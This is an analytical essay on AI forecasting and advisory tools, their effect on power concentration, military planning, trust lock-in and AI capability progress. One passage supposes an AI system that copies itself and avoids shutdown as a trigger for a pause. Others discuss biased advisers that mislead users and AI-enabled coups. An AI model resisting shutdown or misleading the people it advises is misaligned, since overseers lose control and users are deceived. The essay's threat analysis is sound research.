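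It is also getting easier to see an AI's forecasts before deciding whether to trust them, since anyone with a few dollars can ask an AI forecaster about a treaty today. Alexander's movement already knows that two leading systems forecast that its preferred treaty is very unlikely, so agreeing to rely on them would be a concession. The opposing sides could avoid this problem by choosing a method now for questions that a neutral group will write later.

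A promise to follow a forecasting method can stop people from rejecting a good answer because they dislike it, but the method may also give bad answers. If an AI forecaster is excellent on elections but turns out to be poor on AI policy, its users should stop following it on AI policy, even if they promised not to. They could agree beforehand on what would release them from the promise, such as a worse Brier score than a simple baseline on 200 new questions about AI policy. They would have no such test for forecasts about 2100.

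So it may work better to agree on what to do after an observable event. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration said they would worry more if METR found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They could agree now to support a six-month pause if that happens, even if one group then puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 34%. An AI forecaster could estimate how soon the event might happen, so the groups would know how quickly they need to work out the details of the pause.

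## Whether the tools would mainly strengthen the already powerful

A fair agreement to pause AI development is easier to negotiate if both sides have similar forecasts. An AI company with a much better forecaster than its regulator could promise to pause after an event that it knows will probably never happen, and the regulator would think it had won a concession. Some of the most specific warnings about this danger come from supporters of AI forecasting and advisory tools.

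### How foresight becomes power

Some forecasts are valuable only because other people don't have them. A trading firm that learns in March that a port will probably close in May can rent the nearby warehouses before rents go up. If everyone has the same forecast, rents go up immediately and the firm gains nothing.

The powerful would also gain more from a tool that everyone could buy at the same price. Suppose good advice makes any organisation's spending 1% more effective. An agency with a $1 billion annual budget gains $10 million a year, while a town council with $1 million gains $10,000. The agency can therefore justify spending a thousand times as much on better models, private data and staff to act on the advice.

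Forethought warns that if the tools keep getting better as users spend more on computing, those who can afford the best foresight could outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. It also expects people with private information to have a big advantage. A bank, for example, could give its forecaster unpublished data on its customers' payments.

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden use the term "epistemic power concentration" for the possibility that the organisation with the best tools turns its information into money or political influence, which helps it stay ahead. Suppose two firms start with $100 million each, and the better-informed one earns 8% a year while the other earns 5%. After ten years they have $216 million and $163 million. This calculation leaves out that the first firm can also spend some of the extra $53 million on widening its lead in forecasting.

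Powerful organisations can also make their own forecasts come true. Harford is uneasy about accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. He quotes Carissa Véliz, author of a book on prediction and power, who argues that you can be sure where somebody will be tomorrow only if you make them go there. A forecast can also cause what it predicts without anyone intending it. If a widely trusted AI forecaster put a small bank's chance of collapse at 30%, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the collapse. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think this will become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal, which leaves time to work out a response.

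### Who uses the tools now

Military planners are among the best-funded users. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build a prototype of Thunderforge, a system to help commanders plan campaigns, run wargames and anticipate threats, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that staff officers were spending hundreds of hours collecting data from old, incompatible computer systems before they could analyse it. The US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to get Thunderforge first. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the rest of the US military would follow if it worked.

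By October 2026 both commands were using it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. The digest reports that AI agents can build a simulation in hours instead of weeks. In a test, planning teams with AI analysed a mission 36% faster than teams without it, with at least equal quality. These figures need some caution because they come from Scale AI's marketing, which credits the test to an unnamed research organisation. The digest also mentions a US military concept that the force that out-thinks its enemy and decides faster will win. By that standard, the tool is useful only as long as the enemy doesn't have one as good.

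The contracts are growing quickly. Scale AI, which Meta backs, won a $100 million Pentagon deal in September 2025 and a $500 million one in May 2026 for help with sifting data and making decisions (Bloomberg Government, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). That August, another software company, Code Metal, won an $80 million deal to modernize military wargaming (Fore, *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*, 2026). Only part of the $500 million is likely to pay for forecasts or scenarios, but the contract is at least fifty times the size of Coefficient Giving's whole planned call for AI tools.

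In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, published an AI strategy with seven priority projects. One will develop AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another will improve simulations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy relies on American advantages in computing power, AI models, capital markets and operational data. Someone worried about epistemic power concentration would list nearly the same advantages. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) predicts that the first nation to build AI fully into its military decisions "will shape the history of the 21st century".

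Similar software could also be useful outside of combat. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that it can help with nearly any decision that involves interpreting large amounts of varied data. That would include running a hospital system, but also monitoring political dissidents.

The hedge fund Bridgewater has its own forecaster, and so do Google DeepMind and xAI. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, expects AI companies to have a big advantage in improving such tools, because they have the best models and algorithms. Little is public about how these companies use forecasts internally.

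Other users can get good forecasts too, but they have less to combine them with:

| User | Tools they can use | What else affects their position |
|---|---|---|
| Large militaries | Custom systems such as Thunderforge | Classified data and big planning staffs |
| Hedge funds | Their own forecasters | They can trade on a forecast immediately |
| AI companies | Their own models | Plenty of computing power |
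| Legislatures | Commercial forecasters and chatbots | They can demand documents, but have few analysts |
| Small states | Commercial forecasters and chatbots | Few staff and little private data |
| Journalists and the public | Commercial forecasters and chatbots | They can publish what they find, but rely mostly on public information |

Access doesn't guarantee use, though. US intelligence agencies had a classified prediction market for ten years, and analysts hardly ever cited it. Hedge funds are more likely to use a forecast, because they lose money if they ignore a good one.

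### Helping a small group take over

The advocates also want AI tools for coordination. An automated negotiator might help two countries agree to slow down AI, but Forethought warns that some coordination tools could also help small groups gain and keep power. People plotting a coup have to agree in secret on who gets what, and then stop one another from backing out. An AI system that could negotiate confidentially and enforce the deal would help them do both.

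Tools that bind people to their promises can also bind them to their threats. Suppose a government could set up an AI system that would cut off a rival's electricity unless the rival gave up a disputed island. The rival would have a reason to make its own binding threat first. Forethought fears that this could lead to a race to make such threats, and that humanity could commit itself to permanent choices before it is wise enough to make them.

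*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The post builds on an earlier Forethought paper about AI-enabled coups. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The 23% is the sum of the midpoints of wide ranges, such as 2–10% for an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and these ranges rest largely on gut estimates.

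The 23% does not measure the harm from forecasting tools. Torges's routes to power involve advantages such as stolen AI models and vastly superior weapons, and better forecasts of next year's elections would add little to them. Torges also leaves out futures in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it, for instance because people gradually lose track of what is going on. Forecasting and advisory tools would probably have a larger effect in those futures, good or bad.

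Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, so it isn't enough for "the government" to have good tools. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. Better foresight would help officials do that. But on one of the two largest routes, the head of a democratic government works with a leading AI company. They would probably already have the best tools, so legislators, judges and journalists would need good tools of their own to see the danger in time.

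### Trust lock-in

People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. This is usually harmless, but Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry about trust lock-in, in which a tool stays dominant because people already rely on it, even though it doesn't deserve their trust. Someone with a political agenda could build an adviser that only looks neutral. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think it more likely that an early tool will be mediocre, and that its maker will have commercial reasons to let its answers promote it and disparage its rivals.

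Suppose ten ministries adopt the same AI adviser in 2027. By 2030 their report templates have a space for its forecasts, their staff know its quirks, and it can draw on three years of their confidential documents. A rival would have to be much better to justify switching. Officials might also have become worse at spotting the adviser's mistakes, because people who rely on AI for their reasoning can get out of practice.

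Short-run forecasters are the easiest to replace because users can compare their accuracy using Brier scores. Strategic advice has no such score, so users could keep relying on a poor adviser for much longer.

Building early gives a good tool time to establish a track record, but it can also lock in a bad tool. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden aren't convinced that earlier development makes bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will have the advantage of being first regardless, and it might be bad if the people who worry about lock-in left that advantage to others. This is a good reason for a careful developer to compete, but a weaker reason for a donor to pay ministries to adopt whichever tool is ready first, since nobody will have had long to find out whether it is any good.

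### What cheap forecasts change

Until recently, hardly anyone outside large institutions could get top-quality forecasts on their own questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander points out, whereas an AI forecast costs a few dollars. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, anyone who opened a FutureSearch account got $20 of free credit, enough for about four questions. Preseen's system was still in a closed test with a waiting list.

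Cheap analysis could take away an advantage big organisations now have. Forethought notes that investigating what governments and companies are really doing takes a lot of time, so intelligence agencies and large organisations are often better informed than everyone else. If a local newspaper could check a minister's claims about a new dam for a few dollars, the ministry would find it harder to mislead people. The effect would be stronger if many people had similar analyses and knew that others did too.

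The least skilled forecasters have the most to gain from AI forecasting tools. Harford gives ForecastBench scores of 62.8 for ordinary people, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters. An ordinary person who adopted the AI's forecasts would gain six points, while a superforecaster would gain nothing.

AI has also narrowed productivity gaps between workers in some studies. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall, but by about 30% for the less experienced and less skilled. In a separate randomised experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. Leigh still expects the owners of capital to gain the most, and fears that a few AI companies could collect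 tolls from the whole economy.

Forecasts could also widen the wealth gap while making people more equally informed. If a landlord and a tenant both learn that rents will rise by 20%, only the landlord gets richer, though the tenant can try to sign a longer lease.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to reduce the power that experts get from their status. Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted a malaria drug as a treatment for Covid and often suggested that being a scientist was enough to answer his critics. A layperson with a good AI system could check the evidence instead of deferring to Raoult. But if laypeople just defer to the AI, the power passes from the scientist to the company that runs the AI.

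So far, extra spending hasn't produced much of a lead on standard forecasting questions. Cassi overtook the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions with little funding, and general models are only about six months behind specialised ones. A secret lead in ordinary forecasting may therefore not last long. This weakens the worry that the rich will get richer, which assumes that extra spending keeps improving forecasts. But private data and a large staff are harder for rivals to copy.

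Refusing to fund the tools would mainly affect people who can't pay for their own, since generals would still have Thunderforge and hedge funds would still have their forecasts. But this doesn't justify every grant. If a donor pays for a better general-purpose forecaster and publishes the method, the generals and traders can use it too, and they have more money and staff to exploit it.

Donors may also want the powerful to have better foresight. Finnveden especially wants leading AI companies and governments to be well informed when AI becomes capable of transforming the world, because their decisions will matter so much. This makes sense if the main danger is that leaders will cause a catastrophe by mistake, but better advice makes things worse if the main danger is that they will succeed in doing something only they want.

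### One forecast and two sides

A private forecast can hurt somebody even in a simple trade. Suppose a small country will need 100,000 tonnes of grain in six months, when the price is equally likely to be $200 or $400 a tonne. A trading firm offers to fix the price now at $300. If neither side knows which way the price will go, the deal is fair, and the country pays $30 million whatever happens.

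Now suppose the firm has a private forecaster that is always right. The firm offers the fixed price only when grain will cost $200. The country then pays $30 million when grain is cheap and $40 million when it is expensive, or $35 million on average. The forecast moves an average of $5 million from the country to the firm.

If the forecast is public, nobody will agree to a fixed price of $300. The country pays $20 million or $40 million, which still averages $30 million. It no longer loses money to the firm, but it can no longer insure itself against a high price. Six months' warning makes up for this only if the country can use it, for example by planting more.

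A public forecast is more clearly useful to both sides when they face the same danger. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, can each deploy an automated missile-warning system now or spend a year testing it first. If one deploys and the other waits, the first gains 10 points of military advantage and the second loses 10. Each untested system has some chance of starting a war by accident, in which case both countries would lose 100 points. Whatever its rival does, a country therefore gains 10 points by deploying rather than waiting, but its expected loss is 100 points times the chance that its system starts a war. It will wait if it thinks that chance is above 10%.

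Here are the average results if the true chance is 15% for each system, but a government without the forecast believes it is 2%:

| Who has the forecast | What happens | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both deploy | −30 | −30 |
| Only A | A waits and B deploys | −25 | −5 |
| Both | Both wait | 0 | 0 |

In this case A gains 25 points by giving its forecast away. But B may not believe this forecast, because A might be exaggerating the danger to stop B getting ahead. B is more likely to accept the forecast if it can run the forecaster itself, or if the forecaster has a long public record.

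An accurate public forecast can also make both sides worse off. Suppose two governments are waiting because they believe the chance that deploying leads to war is 15%, and then learn that it is 2%. Each will now deploy to get ahead of the other. Neither gets ahead, and each loses 4 points on average from the two small risks of war. To avoid this, they would need an enforceable agreement to wait as well as a good forecast.

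### Remedies and how far people have tried them

The most developed remedy is public evaluation. ForecastBench and Metaculus both compare AI systems publicly, and Wilson published Metaculus's results in December 2026. A small ministry with no AI experts can use these rankings to choose a forecaster. But the rankings cover only the systems that developers enter, so a fund or a military could have a better system without anyone else knowing.

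Finnveden suggests further tests to help reveal a biased adviser. Evaluators could check whether an AI system contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, or becomes evasive on subjects where its developer has a commercial interest. For a more direct test, they could have people discuss a subject with the AI and then answer questions about related topics. If people did worse after the conversation than without it, the AI would probably be misleading them. Finnveden would also consider making it illegal to pay developers to give their AI a more favourable view of the payer.

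Alexander suggests prediction markets as a check on AI forecasters biased by companies or governments. If an American system and a Chinese one disagree about a trade dispute, both can bet, and the one that keeps winning money deserves more trust. People can also rely on the market price without choosing between the two systems. Prediction markets already exist, and AI systems trade on them, but the markets can't settle questions that have no clear outcome.

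Developers have tried openness on a small scale. The Foresight Institute paid for an open-source forecasting bot, and QURI's modelling tools are free. A company can't easily hide a bias in a tool that outsiders can inspect, or cut off users who have their own copy. But a military can also copy an open tool and add classified data to it, so openness reduces the risk of trust lock-in more than the risk of unequal power.

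Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also want the tools to be built by organisations whose incentives match the public good, because a tool's makers shape it through thousands of small decisions about design, access and pricing. The record so far is mixed. Elicit now serves customers who can pay, and the non-profit QURI has stopped developing software.

Sharing the tools among groups that can check one another would do the most about unequal power, but it seems to be the least tried remedy. Finnveden argues that if the tools become powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties should get them at about the same time. He also proposes a truly non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions or review how the rest of government uses it. Groups with different politics could each train or inspect their own systems and see whether the answers agree. The Congressional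 Budget Office does a similar job in estimating the costs of US laws, but no country seems to have set up such an agency for AI forecasts and advice.

A legislature could start much smaller, with a parliamentary committee buying a thousand forecasts for about $8,000. The committee would also need an analyst to choose the questions, challenge the answers and explain them to members, which might cost over $100,000 a year. Where the rules allow it, a donor could help the committee more by paying for the analyst than for a better forecaster.

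## Whether funding the tools speeds up AI itself

Paying for a parliamentary analyst won't make any AI model more capable, but paying for a better forecaster might. If it does, the grant brings the danger closer along with the tool. In the toy model of timing, where a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at any point in a window, the gain becomes

gain = (s − x) / W

where s is how much earlier the tool comes into use, x is how much earlier the dangerous capability arrives, and W is the length of the window. Over a two-year window, a grant that brings the tool forward by 30 days and the danger forward by 4 raises the chance that the tool is in time by 26/730, or 3.6 percentage points.

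That is most of what the grant would have achieved if AI had not sped up. But every other precaution loses those 4 days too. A treaty that still takes as long to negotiate becomes 4/730, or 0.55 percentage points, less likely to be ready in time. If there are seven such precautions, each as useful as the tool, their combined loss of 3.8 points outweighs the gain. A very small speed-up of AI can therefore cancel the benefit of speeding up one tool by much more.

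### Five routes

| Route | How a forecasting grant could advance AI in general | Specific to forecasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers train general models on questions with known answers | Yes |
| Benchmarks | Developers compete for a high score and improve other skills on the way | Partly, since any popular benchmark can do this |
| Scaffolds | Developers reuse the software for searching and weighing evidence | Mostly not |
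| Revenue and talent | Successful tools bring AI companies customers, investors and staff | No |
| Planning | AI agents use better forecasts to choose their actions | Mostly |

Much of a forecasting tool's scaffold can be used for other tasks. An AI system for legal research could use search agents and a supervisor like those in *AIA Forecaster*, the report on Bridgewater's system, though it would not need the statistical correction of probabilities.

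*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another general problem. Forecasting agents usually keep all their evidence and reasoning in one growing text. Chai and colleagues had the agent keep and revise a record of its current beliefs, which improved forecasts even from a model with no extra training. Developers of agents that debug software for hours might borrow the idea, since those agents accumulate notes in the same way. But AI companies already want agents that can handle long tasks, and would probably have found something similar without a forecasting grant.

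Forethought points out that an exciting application can speed up AI by attracting investment, but can also slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. For example, an engineer who leaves a team building coding agents to work on a scenario planner slows down the work on agents, but also helps build a product that can attract investment to AI.

Planning is the most worrying route, because an agent has to predict the results of its possible actions to choose between them. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a LessWrong post by someone who trains forecasting models, predicts that forecasting training will improve AI planning and advice. The training questions included personal decisions, such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" The post argues that training forecasters is safer than building ever more capable agents, since a forecaster only has to return a probability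 and can otherwise be cut off from the world.

That is true of the forecaster by itself, but a developer can easily connect it to an agent that writes a hundred plans, uses the forecaster to estimate each plan's chance of success, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate.

Benchmarks of conditional forecasts are attractive to donors because companies have little reason to pay for them. But a planning agent needs conditional forecasts more than any other kind, so funding these benchmarks could also speed up AI.

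### The funders' answer

In its 2025 call for AI tools, Coefficient Giving named useful training data and "benchmark-climbing" as two ways the projects could speed up AI itself. It still judged that the net effect was more likely to be positive, because the sums were modest and the projects would work on downstream tasks, such as helping models extract and structure knowledge, instead of improving the underlying models. It also expected the tools to make AI more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful. It said it had defined the scope to avoid encouraging capabilities with deceptive potential or agentic potential, meaning the potential to pursue tasks independently.

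The call's exclusion of agents is hard to maintain, because the best forecasters are agents that do their own research. The call gave FutureSearch and the Metaculus bots as examples of existing work, and the model in Mantic's second post for Thinking Machines Lab can also run code. A funder could still allow agents that only read and calculate while excluding those that send emails or spend money, but this exclusion is narrower than the call's wording suggests.

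The modest sums involved may also be weak evidence that the funding won't speed up AI. Coefficient Giving hoped that public tests of sound reasoning would start a "race to the top" among AI developers. If a cheap test can change what the biggest companies work on, it could also speed up AI.

Because people disagree about how bad faster AI would be, Forethought offers a way to weigh the risk instead of a single answer. It expects applications peripheral to AI progress, such as negotiation tools, to have very little effect on AI's overall pace. Other applications could have a larger effect. For example, automating research in one field might help to automate it in another. For these, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the application early with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. It doesn't place forecasting tools in either group.

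The tools could also go from being applications of AI to being part of how it is built. Forethought notes that an application of one generation of AI sometimes becomes a foundation for the next. The LessWrong post advocates this for forecasting. It argues that mathematics and programming are too narrow as practice material, and that AI companies should train their models on predicting real events on a large scale.

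Finnveden's essay for Forethought gives a reason to think that methods that help with understanding the world may do little for building technology, and vice versa. Understanding the world includes forecasting and policy, while building technology includes programming and AI research. Builders get quicker feedback, can often use precise mathematical models, and can split their work into specialised parts. Understanding the world requires combining messy information from many fields and taking more care about political bias.

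Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that it is good for understanding to advance ahead of AI capabilities. One problem with separating the two is that AI research also involves forecasting. A company that could predict which ten of a hundred experiments will succeed would need much less computing power, because it could skip the other ninety.

Finnveden gave substantial input to the call, and its writers consulted Cotton-Barratt, so the agreement among the three answers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

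### What models learn from forecasting

Funding forecasting tools could speed up AI itself if training a model to forecast also makes it better at other things. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* reports the most direct test of this. It trained a small model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions made from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. The model's calibration improved on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). An earlier version of the paper also reported fewer made-up answers on SimpleQA. The paper compares accuracy on general tests as well, but it claims transfer only in calibration.

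Better calibration makes a model more useful without making it much more powerful. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 science questions correctly and says it is 90% sure of every answer. If training lowers its stated confidence to 40%, users know how far to trust it, but it still gets 60 questions wrong. Better calibration could still help an agent somewhat, by letting it check the answers it is least sure of.

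Developers can also get this benefit without forecasting questions. In *CALIBER* (2026), researchers trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, and the models became better calibrated on science and trivia questions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) studies a related skill, producing varied outputs with the right frequencies. Training on inexpensive artificial examples improved this skill in 12 models, and the improvement carried over to ordinary language.

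Skills don't always transfer even from one kind of forecasting to another. The OpenForecaster team trained the same model on 20,000 questions of different kinds and tested it on open-ended ones, such as who will become prime minister. They used a version of the Brier score on which higher is better and a model that claims no confidence in its answers gets 0:

| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions |
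|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.004 |
| Half of each kind | 0.065 |
| Open-ended | 0.086 |

Training on yes-or-no questions hardly helped with open-ended ones. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus either.

The full training made the model's long-term forecasts more consistent overall, reducing violations by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. But its forecasts for an event and for the opposite of that event became less consistent with each other, by 46% and 37%. A model that had become better at general reasoning should have improved on such a simple check.

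*FutureWorld* (2026), by contrast, concludes that training agents to forecast made them better at gathering information and reasoning in general. The agents were trained for eight days on yes-or-no questions about events as they happened. They improved across subjects and also on questions that needed other kinds of answer. These tests were still about future events, though, so they can't show whether the agents would also be better at, say, programming.

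The two results may differ because the FutureWorld agents gathered their own information, whereas OpenForecaster received extracts from news articles. Training seems to change how agents do research. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a model trained to imitate a larger one improved its accuracy on 230 new events from 34.8% to 42.8%, and used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4. The LessWrong post also reported that a model trained with as few as three tool calls per question could make good use of ten. An agent that has learned to keep looking for evidence might do so on other research tasks too.

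Experiments outside forecasting give a rough idea of how well such habits transfer to other tasks. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a small model trained only on simulated household tasks and then tested on mathematics and science. The best version scored 87.7% on mathematics and 53.4% on science. A rival training method using the same kind of tasks reached 86.5% and 52.9%, so the advantage was about a point or less. Training by imitation lowered the science score by 6.9 points. Practice on agent tasks can therefore help or hurt other abilities, depending on the method.

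*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in one field consistently helped with easier problems in others but did little or nothing for the hardest. That would limit how much funding the tools speeds up AI itself, since the hardest problems matter most for advancing AI. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of this transfer between fields as still "actively debated".

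So far, forecasting training has clearly improved calibration in other areas and may improve research habits. No published result seems to show that it makes models better at programming or AI research, but most of these studies didn't test for that. *Future-as-Label* (2026), for instance, tested its model on 500 artificial questions and 293 from Metaculus, all about future events.

### How a small sum could matter

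The grants are tiny as a share of AI spending. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annual revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Even if grantees had paid all $10 million from Coefficient Giving's planned call to those two companies, that would have equaled 0.01% of their annual revenue, or about 53 minutes' worth. If AI progress were proportional to money, the call would have brought AI forward by less than an hour.

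But cost is a poor guide to influence in this field. The OpenForecaster team spent about $3,000 creating its questions, including the test set, and anyone can now train on them. The LessWrong post reports that a few thousand dollars of training made an openly available model forecast better than much larger commercial ones. According to the post, this gain was bigger than the one general models had made in two years. The test had only 100 questions, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

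A benchmark can have a large effect because other people spend money to do well on it. Suppose training general models on forecasting questions speeds up all AI progress by 2%. AI companies would have discovered this eventually, but they discover it six months sooner because of a popular benchmark. Six months of 2% faster progress puts AI 3.7 days ahead. That is a hundred times the effect of the $10 million itself, and close to the 4 days of speedup that could outweigh the benefit of a useful tool.

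The 2% figure is invented. If only calibration transfers, the true figure could be close to zero. It could be negative for a while if companies moved researchers from work that would have advanced AI more to forecasting.

The risk from any one grant is also falling as companies do this work themselves. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe for training a forecaster, so a grant can't reveal that method. The company's *Inkling* (2026) and *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), which announce general-purpose models, both list "epistemics" among the models' capabilities. If companies would have done the same work a month later anyway, funding it now does little good or harm.

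### The least risky projects

Donors take the least risk when they pay for people to use existing forecasters. A grant that buys forecasts, gets a tool through a health agency's security checks, or pays a committee's analyst gives developers no new training data. Experiments on whether AI advice misleads people are nearly as safe, as long as nobody uses the results as a guide to persuasion.

Tests of flattery, bias or unfaithful explanations carry a little more risk of speeding up AI, because developers may train their models to do well on them. A tester can reduce this risk by publishing the scores and keeping the questions secret. Forethought accepts some improvement on unrelated tasks if the intended task benefits more.

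The same precaution would help with a benchmark of conditional forecasts. Its designers could ask about taxes and vaccination programmes and avoid questions about what an AI agent should do next. Agents might still get better at planning, but the benchmark would give developers less direct practice material.

Large public question sets, reusable training environments and general-purpose research scaffolds carry the most risk of speeding up AI. A model with a 2015 knowledge cutoff carries little risk, but a cutoff a century ago would leave so little human-written text that developers would have to train the model mostly on AI-written text. Finnveden, in the essay for Forethought, declines to recommend research on how to do that well, because the research would be very useful for AI capabilities in general.

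Funders could also check, at little cost, whether training a forecaster improves a model's other abilities. They could require anyone who trains one with their money to test the model on programming, mathematics and agent tasks before and after training. If the scores rose sharply, the funder and the developer could decide together whether to publish the method.
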